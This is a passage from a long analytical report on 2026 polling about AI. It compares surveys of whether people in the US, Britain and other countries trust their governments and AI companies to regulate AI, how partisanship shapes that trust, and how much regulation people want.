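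Unlike these questions, Gallup's monthly question measures priority, and its results up to July give a clear baseline for judging the effect of the warnings. A rise in Gallup's technology category from below 0.5% to 3% would be too large to be due to chance, because the margin of error is small for an answer that hardly anyone gives. A reading of 1%, like the one in April, would not show a change.

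### The midterm elections

AI was not among the leading issues when Americans voted on 3 November, eight weeks after Coxon resigned. At the end of October, Saad's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (2026) reported that voters' top priorities were the economy, health care and the Iran war. The largest survey, the AP Voter Poll, covered about 80,000 voters in all 50 states (PBS News, *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms*, 2026). About 4 in 10 called the economy the most important issue facing the country, and about 3 in 10 chose the state of democracy (PBS News, *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues*, 2026). That leaves roughly 3 in 10 voters for all other issues, including health care, immigration, the war and AI.

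These results rule out a surge that put AI near the top of voters' priorities, but there could still have been a smaller rise, say from 6% to 10% on The Argument's question, which would matter to politicians in close races. The October finding that 4 in 10 voters wanted Congress to give priority to AI laws can't show whether such a rise happened, because it is a single reading with no comparable result from before September. Midterm voters also tend to be older than the adult population, and in 2023 older Americans were less likely than younger ones to fear extinction from AI.

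AI did come up in the campaign through data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI systems. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that big majorities of voters opposed building them in their communities. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports another poll, in which 72% opposed an AI data centre near them.

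Data centres were also an issue in Ohio's Senate race, where opponents of local data centres voted for the winner, the Democrat Sherrod Brown, according to exit polls published by CBS News (2026). This doesn't show that data centres decided the race, since Brown also did well among younger voters, independents and people who rated the economy badly. Voters can also oppose a data centre because of noise or electricity bills, without thinking about extinction. Still, the opposition fits Jain's argument that people respond to AI when it affects them directly. But voters can also try to stop a nearby data centre at a council meeting, so the same evidence would also fit an explanation based on powerlessness.

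### Slower changes since 2023

Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), an annual survey in 32 countries, found that attitudes toward AI in general have changed little since a sudden shift between 2022 and 2023, when people first encountered ChatGPT. The survey is a poor test of the September warnings, because an annual survey can easily miss an effect that lasts only a few weeks. It also covers how excited or nervous people feel about AI, which may have little to do with their views on extinction.

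The American figures look just as stable, but only because large changes in two age groups cancel out. According to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), the share of adults who are more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, and was 52% again in June 2026. Between 2023 and 2026, that share rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64. An average across 32 countries could conceal even more changes of this kind.

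Britain is an exception to this stability. In the Office for National Statistics' surveys, the share of adults who thought AI had more risks than benefits was 26% in November 2023 and 25% in August 2024, then rose to 38% by June 2026. The share answering "don't know" fell by only 5 points between the last two surveys, so most of the 13-point rise must have come from people who would earlier have said that the benefits were greater or that the two were equal. The rise came before the September warnings.

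AI is more likely to become a political priority because of jobs than because of extinction risk. In the Pew survey, 71% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of workers worried that technology could make their job obsolete, up 7 points from a year earlier.

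The change is larger in Britain, where the share of adults who counted employment among the country's important issues rose from 31% in June 2024 to 54% in June 2026. The survey doesn't show how much of the rise was due to AI, but nearly half of adults under 50 thought AI could put their own job at risk. A government could respond to these voters with retraining schemes and unemployment benefits without doing anything about extinction risk.

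## How far people in different countries trust their government to regulate AI

About half of the people in the largest international surveys trust their own country or government to regulate AI. The share is lower in the United States and Japan, and far higher in India and Indonesia. In most other countries, it depends heavily on the pollster. None of the trust questions mentions extinction.

### Two surveys from early 2025

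*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries. Pew asked people how much they trusted the United States, China, the European Union and their own country to regulate the use of AI effectively. People could answer "a lot", "some", "not too much", "none at all" or "not sure", and Pew counts the first two as trust. In the median country, 55% trusted their own country and 32% did not. Trust in their own country ranged from 89% in India to 22% in Greece.

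Outside the United States, Pew surveyed 28,333 adults between January and April 2025. It interviewed people by phone in 13 mostly rich countries and face to face in ten others, and used a panel recruited by random sampling in Australia.

Ipsos (2025) surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries, mostly online, and asked whether they agreed with the statement "I trust the government of [their country] to regulate AI responsibly". On average 54% agreed and 37% disagreed. Agreement was highest in Singapore, at 81%, and lowest in the United States, at 31%. Ipsos added the question in 2025, so there are no earlier results to compare.

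The two headline figures, 55% and 54%, are close mostly by coincidence. One is a median and the other a mean, and they cover different sets of countries. In the 21 countries that both pollsters covered, the average was 56% for Pew and 49% for Ipsos. The two results for a typical country were 14 points apart, with Pew higher in some countries and Ipsos higher in others. The table shows 13 of the 21.

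| Country | Trust their country (Pew) | Trust their government (Ipsos) | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 89% | 65% | +24 |
| Indonesia | 74% | 76% | −2 |
| Germany | 70% | 49% | +21 |
| Canada | 64% | 40% | +24 |
| Britain | 57% | 39% | +18 |
| Hungary | 56% | 33% | +23 |
| Spain | 55% | 55% | 0 |
| Mexico | 50% | 67% | −17 |
| France | 47% | 42% | +5 |
| United States | 44% | 31% | +13 |
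| Japan | 41% | 32% | +9 |
| Italy | 37% | 50% | −13 |
| Argentina | 33% | 61% | −28 |

The two surveys' rankings of the 21 countries barely match, which suggests that the surveys don't both measure the same thing well. The correlation between them is about 0.3, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. Without India and Indonesia, which rank high in both surveys, it is about zero.

Rankings based on either survey alone are therefore unreliable. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual collection of data on AI, correctly notes that the United States had the lowest trust of any country in the Ipsos survey. But Japan was only one point higher and Hungary two, differences well within the margin of error. In Pew's survey, five countries scored below the United States: Greece, Argentina, Brazil, Italy and Japan.

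It's still safe to say that Americans are relatively distrustful, though this probably has little to do with AI. According to the Partnership for Public Service's *How trust in the U.S. government compares with democracies*, the United States would rank 31st out of 39 countries on trust in the national government.

### Why the American figure is 44% in one survey and 31% in the other

A gap of 13 points is too large to be due to chance. Pew reports a margin of error of 1.9 points for its American sample and Ipsos reports 3.5 points for samples of a thousand, so the margin of error for the difference is about 4 points.

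Timing doesn't explain the difference either, because the surveys overlapped. Pew surveyed Americans from 24 to 30 March 2025, and Ipsos ran its survey from 21 March to 4 April.

The way people took the survey doesn't explain the difference between the Pew and Ipsos results either. Everyone in Ipsos's American sample answered online, as did 3,460 of Pew's 3,605 American respondents. Even if all 145 people who answered Pew by phone had expressed trust, leaving them out would lower Pew's figure only to about 42%, ignoring weights. The share of people who didn't take a side was also similar in the two surveys, at 9% and 11%.

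Ipsos left out Americans aged 75 and over, roughly a tenth of adults. Even if all of them trusted the government, including them would raise the 31% only to about 38%, which would not close the gap.

The remaining differences are in the wording and the people sampled. The biggest wording difference is that Ipsos asked about "the government" and Pew about "the United States". Carol, the hypothetical respondent from the first section, has no confidence in the federal government but wants independent safety standards. She would disagree with the Ipsos statement, but she could tell Pew that she had some trust in the United States if she was thinking of state legislatures, courts and independent experts.

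Pew's format may also have made it easier to express trust. Respondents needed only "some trust" to count as trusting, and only 8% of Americans said they had a lot. People also rated the United States in the same set of questions as China, which only 13% of Americans trusted to regulate AI, and the comparison may have made the United States look better. The Ipsos format should have raised its figure, because people tend to agree with statements they are shown. The effect of the other differences may therefore be larger than 13 points.

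Results from other countries give this explanation some support. Pew's figure was higher than Ipsos's in 14 of the 21 countries that both surveyed. The gap was 19 points in Australia, where Pew used an online panel, but averaged only 10 points in the 12 shared countries that Pew surveyed by phone. This suggests that people being more polite about their country when talking to an interviewer is not the main reason for the gap.

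In Britain, 68% of people in the YouGov study mentioned in the first section had little or no confidence in *the government* to regulate AI effectively, but only 30% in Pew's survey had little or no trust in *the United Kingdom* to do so. Both questions were about effective regulation, so the difference between Pew's "effectively" and Ipsos's "responsibly" is probably not what matters most. But the British studies also differ in other ways, so this comparison is not conclusive.

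The wording can't fully explain the gap, because the gap is reversed in Italy, Poland, Argentina, Brazil and Mexico. Differences between the samples may also matter. Pew's American panel is a probability sample, while Ipsos relies on opt-in panels. But Pew's response rate was only 3%, counting everyone who declined or dropped out at any stage, which reduces this advantage.

The difference in wording is the most likely main cause of the American gap, but this is only a guess without a proper experiment. A pollster could run one cheaply by giving each wording to a random half of the same sample. The 31% figure is probably the better guide to whether people trust their government on extinction risk, since those respondents were at least judging the government.

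### What online samples miss in poorer countries

Ipsos says its samples in 12 countries, including Brazil, Indonesia, Mexico, South Africa and Thailand, are more urban, educated or affluent than the general population. It advises treating the results from these countries as the views of the more "connected" part of society.

Questions about knowledge of AI show the size of the distortion most clearly. In the Ipsos survey, 91% of Indonesians agreed that they had a good understanding of what AI is. When Pew interviewed Indonesians face to face, 43% had heard or read nothing about it. Some of the 91% surely overstated their understanding, but the two pollsters must also have reached very different groups of people.

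Ipsos's online surveys don't consistently show more trust than Pew's in poorer countries, although people who are online tend to be more excited about AI, and people who are more excited tend to trust their government more to regulate it. The Ipsos figures are 17 points higher than Pew's in Mexico and 12 points higher in Brazil, but they are lower in South Africa and Turkey and almost the same in Indonesia. The gap is largest in Argentina, even though Ipsos considers its sample there representative of adults under 75.

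Face-to-face surveys reach more of the population, but they also collect opinions from people who have never thought about the subject. In India, only 46% of adults told Pew they had heard even a little about AI, while 89% trusted India to regulate it effectively. So at least 43% of Indian adults (89 minus 46) expressed trust without saying they had heard of AI. Their answers probably reflect confidence in India as a country, so they are not good evidence that people approve of its AI policy.

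### Where criticising the government is risky

Neither Pew's survey nor the published Ipsos figures on trust in government include China. University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025) covers China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and 44 other countries, but it asks how much confidence people have in their government "to develop and use AI in the best interests of the public", not how much they trust it to regulate AI. Someone could trust their government to use AI well and still doubt that it would stand up to an AI company.

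In the advanced economies, 58% of people had at least moderate confidence in their government, but only 26% had high confidence. In the emerging economies, 65% had at least moderate confidence. At least half of people had low confidence in 13 countries, including the United States, Japan, Argentina, Italy and Hungary. These results agree with Pew about Argentina and with Ipsos about Hungary, so they don't show that either pollster is generally right. Trust is low in the United States and Japan in all three surveys.

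Confidence was highest in Norway, Singapore, India, the UAE, Saudi Arabia and China, where it ranged from 65% to 90%. Unlike Norwegians, people in China, Saudi Arabia and the UAE can get into serious trouble for insulting their government, and they may not feel safe answering candidly even if a pollster promises anonymity.

Fear is unlikely to explain all of the confidence in these countries, though. Over 90% of people in China and Saudi Arabia also had at least moderate confidence in big technology companies, as did over 90% in India and Nigeria. If people were only hiding their views of the government, their answers about companies should be less positive. This evidence is weaker for China, where criticising a large company may also feel unsafe.

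Researchers can use a list experiment to estimate how many people hide their distrust of the government. A random half of the sample sees four harmless statements, and the other half sees the same four plus "I trust the government to regulate AI". Everyone reports only how many statements they agree with, so nobody has to reveal their answer to the added one. If the averages are 2.0 and 2.6, about 60% of people agree with the added statement. If 85% had said yes when asked directly, about 25 points of that would be due to caution or politeness. Nobody appears to have published a list experiment on trust in AI regulation, so high figures from authoritarian countries are best treated as upper limits.

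### Trust in the EU, the United States and China

Most of the world's people also depend on how foreign governments regulate AI. American and Chinese companies build most of the leading AI systems, and if one country failed to prevent an extinction-level disaster, people in every other country would die too. A Dutch voter may fully trust the Dutch government to regulate AI and still worry about what the US government allows.

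Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* reports the answers on these outside regulators.

| Regulator | Median share who trust it | Median share who do not |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 53% | 34% |
| United States | 37% | 48% |
| China | 27% | 60% |

In Pew's survey, 68% of Dutch respondents trusted their own country to regulate AI, and the same share trusted the EU, but only 35% trusted the United States and 25% trusted China. In France, trust in the United States was even lower, at 21%.

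Nigerians and Kenyans, by contrast, trusted the United States, China and the EU to regulate AI more than they trusted their own countries. The difference was slight in Kenya but large in Nigeria, where 79% trusted the United States, 79% China and 72% the EU, but only 46% trusted Nigeria. Americans trusted the EU (43%) about as much as the United States (44%).

People's trust in another country to regulate AI probably depends more on that country's reputation than on its rules. Pew Research Center found that in Turkey, 57% of people with a favourable view of the United States trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12% of those with an unfavourable view. Few Turks are likely to have formed these opinions by studying American AI policy.

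Low trust can also mean that many people are unsure. Only 43% of Japanese people trusted the EU, but 37% were unsure and 21% distrusted it. Their views of China were much more definite, with 7% trusting it and 73% distrusting it.

### What the trust questions leave out

All of these questions are about AI in general. Before asking about trust, Pew's international questionnaire described AI as designed to learn tasks that humans typically do, "for instance recognizing speech or pictures". People who had just heard that description were more likely to be thinking of everyday technology, such as phones, than of human extinction.

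The University of Melbourne and KPMG asked about 13 specific dangers, including hacking, misinformation, job loss and harm to the environment, but not about extinction or losing control of AI. The closest items were "system failure" and "manipulation or harmful use", and about eight in ten people were at least moderately concerned about each.

In the same survey, 83% of people were not aware of any law, regulation or policy on AI in their country. If they trust their government to regulate AI, that trust is mostly a guess about how it would behave. People can also trust their government while being dissatisfied with the present rules. In Germany, 70% told Pew they trusted their country to regulate AI effectively, but only 33% in the Melbourne survey thought that existing laws and safeguards were adequate.

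No international survey seems to have asked whether people trust their government to prevent a catastrophe caused by AI. The nearest data come from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, which regularly surveys trust in public institutions. Its *Views of government decision making on complex policy issues and trust* covers whether people think their government would regulate new technologies such as AI appropriately, to help businesses and citizens use them responsibly. It also covers whether they think public institutions would be ready to protect people's lives in a large-scale emergency.

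People in OECD countries are more confident in their governments to handle emergencies than to regulate new technologies. A majority thought that institutions would be ready to protect lives in an emergency. OECD's *Government at a Glance 2025* (2025) reports that 41.4% were confident in the regulation of new technologies in 2023. That is about the same as the 40% who had high or moderately high trust in their national government in OECD's *Trust steadies but people still do not feel heard* (2026).

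The emergency figure does not show that people trust governments to deal with extinction risk. Most respondents were presumably thinking of floods, earthquakes or another pandemic, where the government's job is to rescue people once something has gone wrong. Extinction would leave nobody to rescue, so governments would have to act beforehand, against a danger that has never happened and that many voters rank below the cost of living. The OECD survey also had a question on whether governments balance the interests of different generations, which is closer to that kind of foresight, and fewer people were confident about this than about emergencies.

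## What makes people trust or distrust their government on AI

Trust in government to regulate AI depends partly on which party is in power. After Donald Trump succeeded Joe Biden as US president, Democrats went from having more confidence than Republicans in the government's ability to regulate AI to having less. But under both presidents, most supporters of the president's own party lacked confidence, so something other than party must be keeping trust low. Fear of AI, general distrust of institutions and a poor opinion of AI companies are plausible causes, though the evidence for them is mostly correlational.

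### Who governs

In most of the 25 countries Pew surveyed in early 2025, supporters of the governing party were more likely than other people to trust their country to regulate AI (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025, *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI*). In a few of these countries, people who didn't support the governing party were also less likely to answer. This difference in response rates alone can create a gap in trust. For example, if 60% of supporters trust their country, 30% don't and 10% give no answer, while the figures for everyone else are 50%, 25% and 25%, supporters appear 10 points more trusting even though trust outweighs distrust by two to one in both groups.

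The American figures are stronger evidence because the Pew Research Center asked the same question under two presidents. The table, from its *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026), shows the share of each party, including independents who lean towards it, with little or no confidence in the government and in companies.

| Little or no confidence in | Party | 2024 | February 2026 | Change in points |
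|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government to regulate AI effectively | Republicans | 70% | 61% | −9 |
| US government to regulate AI effectively | Democrats | 54% | 74% | +20 |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | Republicans | 60% | 53% | −7 |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | Democrats | 59% | 65% | +6 |

Democrats were more doubtful than Republicans in 2026 but 16 points less doubtful in 2024, so the explanation has to be something that changed between the two surveys. The obvious candidate is the change of president. A lasting difference between the parties, such as Democrats being warier of new technology or expecting more from a regulator, would have made Democrats the more doubtful party in both years.

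People switching parties can't explain much of the reversal. Even if every newcomer to the Democrats lacked confidence in the government, newcomers would have to make up more than 40% of the party to raise the share who lack confidence from 54% to 74%.

Growing fear of AI is a more serious rival explanation, since liberals became much more worried about AI over roughly the same period. Democrats went from 16 points less doubtful than Republicans about the government to 13 points more doubtful, a swing of 29 points. The swing on companies was 13 points, which gives a rough idea of how much fear of AI could explain. If fear caused all of that swing, and affected views of the government just as much, it would leave 16 points for the change of president to explain. The effect of the change of president could be larger, because Trump's dealings with technology executives may have lowered Democrats'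 opinion of the companies too.

The reversal could be a reaction to the president's party or to his policies. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI safety in January 2025, which gave anyone who wanted stricter rules a reason to lose confidence, whatever their party. A pollster could separate the two explanations by describing the same AI policy to everyone, but attributing it to Trump for a random half of the sample and to a Democrat for the other half.

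Which party holds the presidency affects who distrusts the government on AI more than how many people do. Most Democrats (54%) lacked confidence in the government under Biden, and most Republicans (61%) did under Trump. The national figure rose only from 62% to 67% in Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 adults, because the changes in the two parties partly cancelled out. Electing a president from the other party would probably change which voters are most distrustful, but if the pattern holds, most Americans would still lack confidence.

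The partisan gap seems to widen the more directly a question refers to the people in office. It was 13 points when Pew asked about "the U.S. government". When CBS News (2026) asked in May whether US government policy would make sure that AI is used in appropriate ways, 52% of Republicans and 20% of Democrats said it would, a gap of 32 points. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) found that 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans thought Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump. That 65-point gap was the smallest among the eight issues in the survey. The gaps on immigration, inflation and the economy were 75 or 76 points.

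Many Americans have no settled view on which party would handle AI better. In Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026), 32% trusted the Democrats more on AI and 23% trusted Trump and the Republicans, but 44% trusted neither or were unsure. Only 20% said the same about immigration. In an NBC News poll reported by The Washington Times (2026), voters also trusted neither party to deal with the issues AI will create. When Fox News (2026) asked which party would handle AI better, 51% of registered voters chose the Democrats, 46% chose the Republicans, and only 3% chose neither. Some of those partisan answers must be weakly held, since so many people decline to pick a party when a poll makes that easy.

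### Feelings about AI

In 19 of the 25 countries Pew surveyed, people who were more excited than concerned about AI in daily life were more likely to trust their country to regulate it than those who were more concerned than excited. The gap was 35 percentage points in Greece.

People's feelings about AI could affect their trust in government, because those who think AI is mostly harmless will think the government has an easy job. A Greek who expects mass unemployment needs much more from a regulator than one who expects better translation software and faster medical scans. Trust could also affect feelings, because people who believe someone competent is in charge have less reason to worry. Both effects could occur at once, and researchers can't separate them with a single survey.

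Or something else could influence both worry and distrust. One possibility is American party loyalty, since Democrats are now more worried about AI and less confident in the government than Republicans, but its contribution appears small in a rough calculation. In September 2026, YouGov found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. If the two parties are the same size, Pew's figures for lack of confidence apply, and worry has no connection with distrust inside either party, then 69% of the worried and 66% of everyone else would lack confidence, a gap of only 3 points. If the actual American gap is anywhere near the Greek one, it must have causes other than party.

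CBS News (2026) reports that people who doubted that government policy would ensure appropriate use of AI were especially likely to expect AI to eliminate jobs. It is again unclear whether they doubt the government because they expect job losses, or expect job losses because they think the government will not prevent them.

Following the same people over time would help to show which comes first, feelings about AI or trust in government. Feelings about AI can change quickly enough to make this practical. According to Navigator Research, about as many Republicans viewed AI favourably as unfavourably in September 2026, but by early October favourable views led by 15 points. Asking the same Republicans about trust in government in both months would have shown whether those who warmed to AI also became more trusting. Better still, researchers could run an experiment in which they give a random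 half of the sample an encouraging text about AI and then ask everyone about trust.

Even if its cause is unknown, the correlation helps estimate how many people both fear extinction and fault the government. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll of October 2026, 62% of voters worried about humanity's future and 57% faulted the administration, so between 19% and 57% must have done both. If the two views were unrelated, the overlap would be 35% (62% times 57%). If worried people are more likely to distrust the government, as in most of the countries Pew surveyed, the overlap is larger. This is an extrapolation, because Pew asked about AI in daily life, not extinction, but "more than a third" is a better guess than the range alone.

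### General trust in institutions

Most people know little about AI policy, so they may base their answers to survey questions about it on their general opinion of government. In the OECD's trust survey, 43% of people in member countries reported low or no trust in their national government, slightly more than the share who trust it (OECD, 2026). People tend to trust their courts, police, civil servants and local councils considerably more. An independent AI regulator might therefore start with more public trust than the ministers who set it up.

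OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) reports that 42% of people in 2025 expected their government to regulate new technologies appropriately, from 26% in Latvia to 60% in Switzerland. The average had hardly changed since 2023, but the share rose by 12 points in South Korea and by at least 5 in Britain and Australia. Australia, unlike Britain, kept the same governing party between the surveys, so a change of party isn't the only thing that can raise confidence.

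The OECD also examined which opinions go with optimism about governments' *own use* of AI, a separate subject from regulation. Respondents said whether they were confident that government agencies using AI would achieve each of six things, such as cutting costs, protecting personal data and keeping humans in charge of critical decisions. On average, 35% of people were confident about none of them. The researchers then counted each person's confident answers and used a regression to estimate how that count varied with other opinions, holding age, education, country and knowledge of AI constant.

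Optimism was most strongly associated with confidence that the government would regulate new technologies appropriately. People with this confidence were confident about 0.75 more of the six outcomes than otherwise similar people. Trust in the national government was also associated with optimism, but less strongly, in a model that included both opinions. People's views of how their government handles technology therefore seem partly separate from their views of the government as a whole.

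The OECD describes the result as a possible "virtuous cycle", in which good regulation makes people more positive about government AI, which in turn raises trust. The regression can't show that one leads to the next, because each person gave all these answers in the same survey, and someone in a generous mood may have scored everything higher.

Confidence about long-term problems had a similar but weaker association. People who expected their country to cut greenhouse gas emissions were confident about 0.39 more outcomes, and people who thought the government would balance the interests of present and future generations were confident about 0.4 more. Only 34% of people were confident about the balance between generations. The OECD's explanation for these associations is that people form a general idea of whether their government can deal with slow or complicated problems and apply it to each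 new one. If so, attitudes on extinction risk may depend heavily on how governments have handled climate change.

General trust in government does not fully explain people's confidence on AI. It varies little with age, while the share of people with no confidence in any of the six AI outcomes rises from 24% among adults under 30 to 41% among those aged 50 and over. Older people must have doubts about AI itself, or about governments using it, that have little to do with their general trust in government.

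Within a country, people who trust the government tend to be more optimistic about its use of AI, but high-trust countries aren't always more optimistic than low-trust ones. In Norway, more than 40% of people had no confidence in any of the six outcomes, although the Melbourne survey placed Norwegians among the most confident in their government's use of AI. Raising general trust in a country's government might therefore increase trust on AI less than the differences between individuals suggest.

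People may also trust their government more when they feel they have a say in politics. Those who feel this way are much more likely to trust the government, according to OECD's *Socioeconomic conditions, political agency and trust* (2026), but only 31% do. The link could plausibly hold for AI too, since few voters have been asked how fast companies should develop it. But trust could also come first, because people who already trust the government may be more willing to believe that it listens to them.

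### Trust in AI companies

Americans distrust AI companies about as much as they distrust the government, and which they distrust more depends on the question. In Pew's February 2026 survey, 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 67% had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate it. But "U.S. companies" includes hospitals and banks that use AI, as well as the firms that build it. When Quinnipiac University Poll asked in September about the leaders of AI companies, 74% had little or no trust in them, including 45% who had none.

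Most people's opinions of AI company leaders can't be based on knowledge of the people who run the leading AI developers. In Navigator's October survey, 65% were unfamiliar with Sam Altman of OpenAI and 83% with Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg are far better known, and both are unpopular overall, though Republicans with a favourable view of Musk outnumber those with an unfavourable one by 31 points. Many respondents probably think of Musk and Zuckerberg when asked about "leaders of AI companies", and so answer partly on the basis of politics.

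Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 27% of adults trust businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. The share fell from 30% to 20% among adults under 30 and from 41% to 35% among Republicans, who remained the most trusting political group. Pew found Republicans growing *more* confident in companies. Both findings can be true because Pew's comparison starts in 2024, and Gallup's 2026 trust figure is still above those of 2023 and 2024.

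According to Pew's figures, Democrats lost confidence in both the government and companies between 2024 and 2026, while Republicans gained confidence in both. This doesn't fit a pattern in which people turn to the government because they distrust companies, or the reverse.

Distrust of AI companies may make people distrust a government that seems too close to those companies. CBS News found that 78% of Americans thought AI companies were encouraging the use of AI to give themselves more power. According to Navigator Research, Trump argued at a summit with technology executives in September that AI companies should "self-regulate", which probably won't reassure people who think the companies want power. If distrust does spread this way, distrust of companies should be less closely linked to distrust of government under a president who regulates strictly. Pew could test this by checking whether,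 in its 2024 data, people who distrusted companies were as likely to distrust the government under Biden as under Trump.

In March 2026, 76% of Americans also thought businesses weren't doing enough to be transparent about their use of AI, while only 12% thought they were (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). The 76% was up from 73% a year earlier, but a 3-point change could easily be chance.

### What leaders say and do

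On 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei's essay on slowing down, Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). He argued that the United States had to beat China in AI, according to *'People despise Trump' on red hot issue sweeping the nation* (2026) in Raw Story, a strongly anti-Trump outlet. The same month, he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "strong and smart" president, according to EconoTimes' *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

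His tone later softened. On 4 October he announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force". In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the country far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

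Several polls from these months asked about Trump's handling of AI. The earliest is *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026), from the University of Massachusetts Amherst's UMass Poll. *Trump and AI* (2026), the next, is a short online poll whose interviews began the day after the "hoax" remark.

| Poll | Who answered | Approve, or say he has handled AI well | Disapprove, or say he has handled it poorly |
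|---|---|---|---|
| UMass Poll, published 14 September | 1,000 adults | 23% | 57% |
| *Trump and AI*, 15–16 September | 1,007 likely voters | 19% | 52% |
| Navigator Research, 1–5 October | Americans | 33% | 52% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, November | Registered voters | 26% | 56% |

None of these polls isolates the effect of anything Trump said. Disapproval was 5 points lower in the poll just after the "hoax" remark than in the one before it, and approval was 14 points higher in a poll two weeks later. Differences in samples and questions are a much more likely explanation than real changes in opinion. In *Trump and AI*, 29% were unsure, about twice the share who gave no verdict in Navigator's survey. The Associated Press and NORC found 67% disapproval in October, 15 points above Navigator's figure for the same month. Differences this large would hide a 3- or 4-point effect from a presidential remark.

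The only comparison that uses the same question over time ends too early to show whether the remark changed opinions. In the UMass Poll, the share who said Trump had handled AI poorly rose by 7 points between March and September, and the share who said "not well at all" rose from 36% to 43%. The interviews had ended before the university published the results on the day of the remark, so the remark can't have caused the rise.

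Even a well-timed poll could not easily separate the effect of Trump's remark from that of other events that week. Coxon's resignation, Hubinger's estimate and Amodei's essay all came in the six days before the remark, and any of them could have made people less satisfied with the government. Researchers could avoid this problem by showing the remark to a random half of respondents before asking about trust. But that would measure the effect of reading the remark in a survey, and many people never come across a president's statements in ordinary life. In Navigator's survey, 59% of respondents had heard little or nothing about Trump's order officially renaming AI "Super Intelligence".

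Opinions of Trump's handling of AI mostly follow opinions of Trump. *Trump and AI* found that 95% of Democrats disapproved of him overall and 86% disapproved of his AI policy. Republicans were less decided on AI. While 77% approved of him overall, only 40% approved of his AI policy and 42% were unsure. Leaving out unsure voters of every party, 38% approved of him overall and 27% approved of his AI policy. The gap was smaller in November. Among voters with an opinion, 32% approved of his handling of AI in the Reuters/Ipsos poll, and about 36% approved of him overall in Ipsos (2026). His 26% approval on AI was also in line with his 29% on the economy and 21% on inflation. Very little in these ratings needs to be explained by what he has said about AI.

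His statements could still affect people's views on the narrower question of whether he takes the danger seriously. In *Trump and AI*, 76% of likely voters put safety ahead of innovation, but only 13% thought Trump did. Even among Republicans, 73% preferred safety and 28% thought it was his priority. Many of his own supporters therefore seem to think his priorities differ from theirs, and his calling the risk a hoax may have confirmed this for them. But the poll has no earlier results to compare with, so they may have thought the same in August.

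In Britain, Prime Minister Andy Burnham took almost the opposite position. On 30 November he called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon start to improve itself without human direction. The Prime Minister's Office published the call as *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Burnham plans to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek an international agreement on human oversight and independent checks. He will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

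No poll of British trust since Burnham's speech appears to have been published, so the speech's effect is unknown. YouGov could repeat its question on confidence in the government to regulate AI, but that question is mainly about competence, while the speech is evidence of willingness. A voter could be convinced by the speech that Burnham takes the danger seriously and still doubt that a British prime minister can do much about systems built in California and China.

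## What people want governments to do, and whether they think it is enough

About two-thirds of Americans think the government has done too little to regulate AI, and more than eight in ten want independent safety standards for the companies that build it. Support for tougher measures depends much more on how pollsters ask. Between 30% and 64% want to stop developing powerful AI until it is safe, depending on which other answers pollsters offer. Caution can become the minority view when pollsters tell people it would mean letting China take the lead.

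### Whether the government has done enough

In most polls, the question closest to whether the government takes AI seriously is whether it is doing enough about it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked American adults a question of this kind in February and March 2026 and again in June and July. The share who said "too little" went from 65% to 68%, "about the right amount" fell from 26% to 22%, and "too much" stayed at 8%. Before rounding, "too little" rose by 2.5 points, with a margin of error of about 4.7, so the rise could easily be chance.

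Of the 1,320 respondents in the second round, 1,241 had also taken part in the first. Comparing their answers across the two rounds makes the test more precise by removing the error that comes from sampling two different groups. By this method, the rise was 3.4 points with a margin of error of 3.7, which is still not quite significant.

There was a lot of movement beneath that steady total. When the same people answer twice, the margin of error for the change in a share is roughly

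1.96 × √(design effect × share who changed their answer / n)

Just over a quarter of the 1,241 people switched between "too little" and some other answer, as calculated from the margin of error (3.7 percentage points) and the design effect (1.67). About 15% must have moved to "too little" and about 12% away from it. Many Americans who fault the government on AI therefore seem to hold that opinion loosely, which fits with how few of them rank AI among the top issues.

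Over the same four months, opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%, so the survey can detect a real shift in opinion. But voters did not become much more likely to say that the government should have regulated AI more.

Many people who are optimistic about AI still want more regulation. In the first round, 83% of those who expected AI's impact on the country to be very negative said there was too little regulation, as did 43% of those who expected it to be very positive, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center. By the summer, majorities of both Democrats (80%) and Republicans (58%) held this view, as did majorities of people who used AI heavily (63%) and people who never used it (71%).

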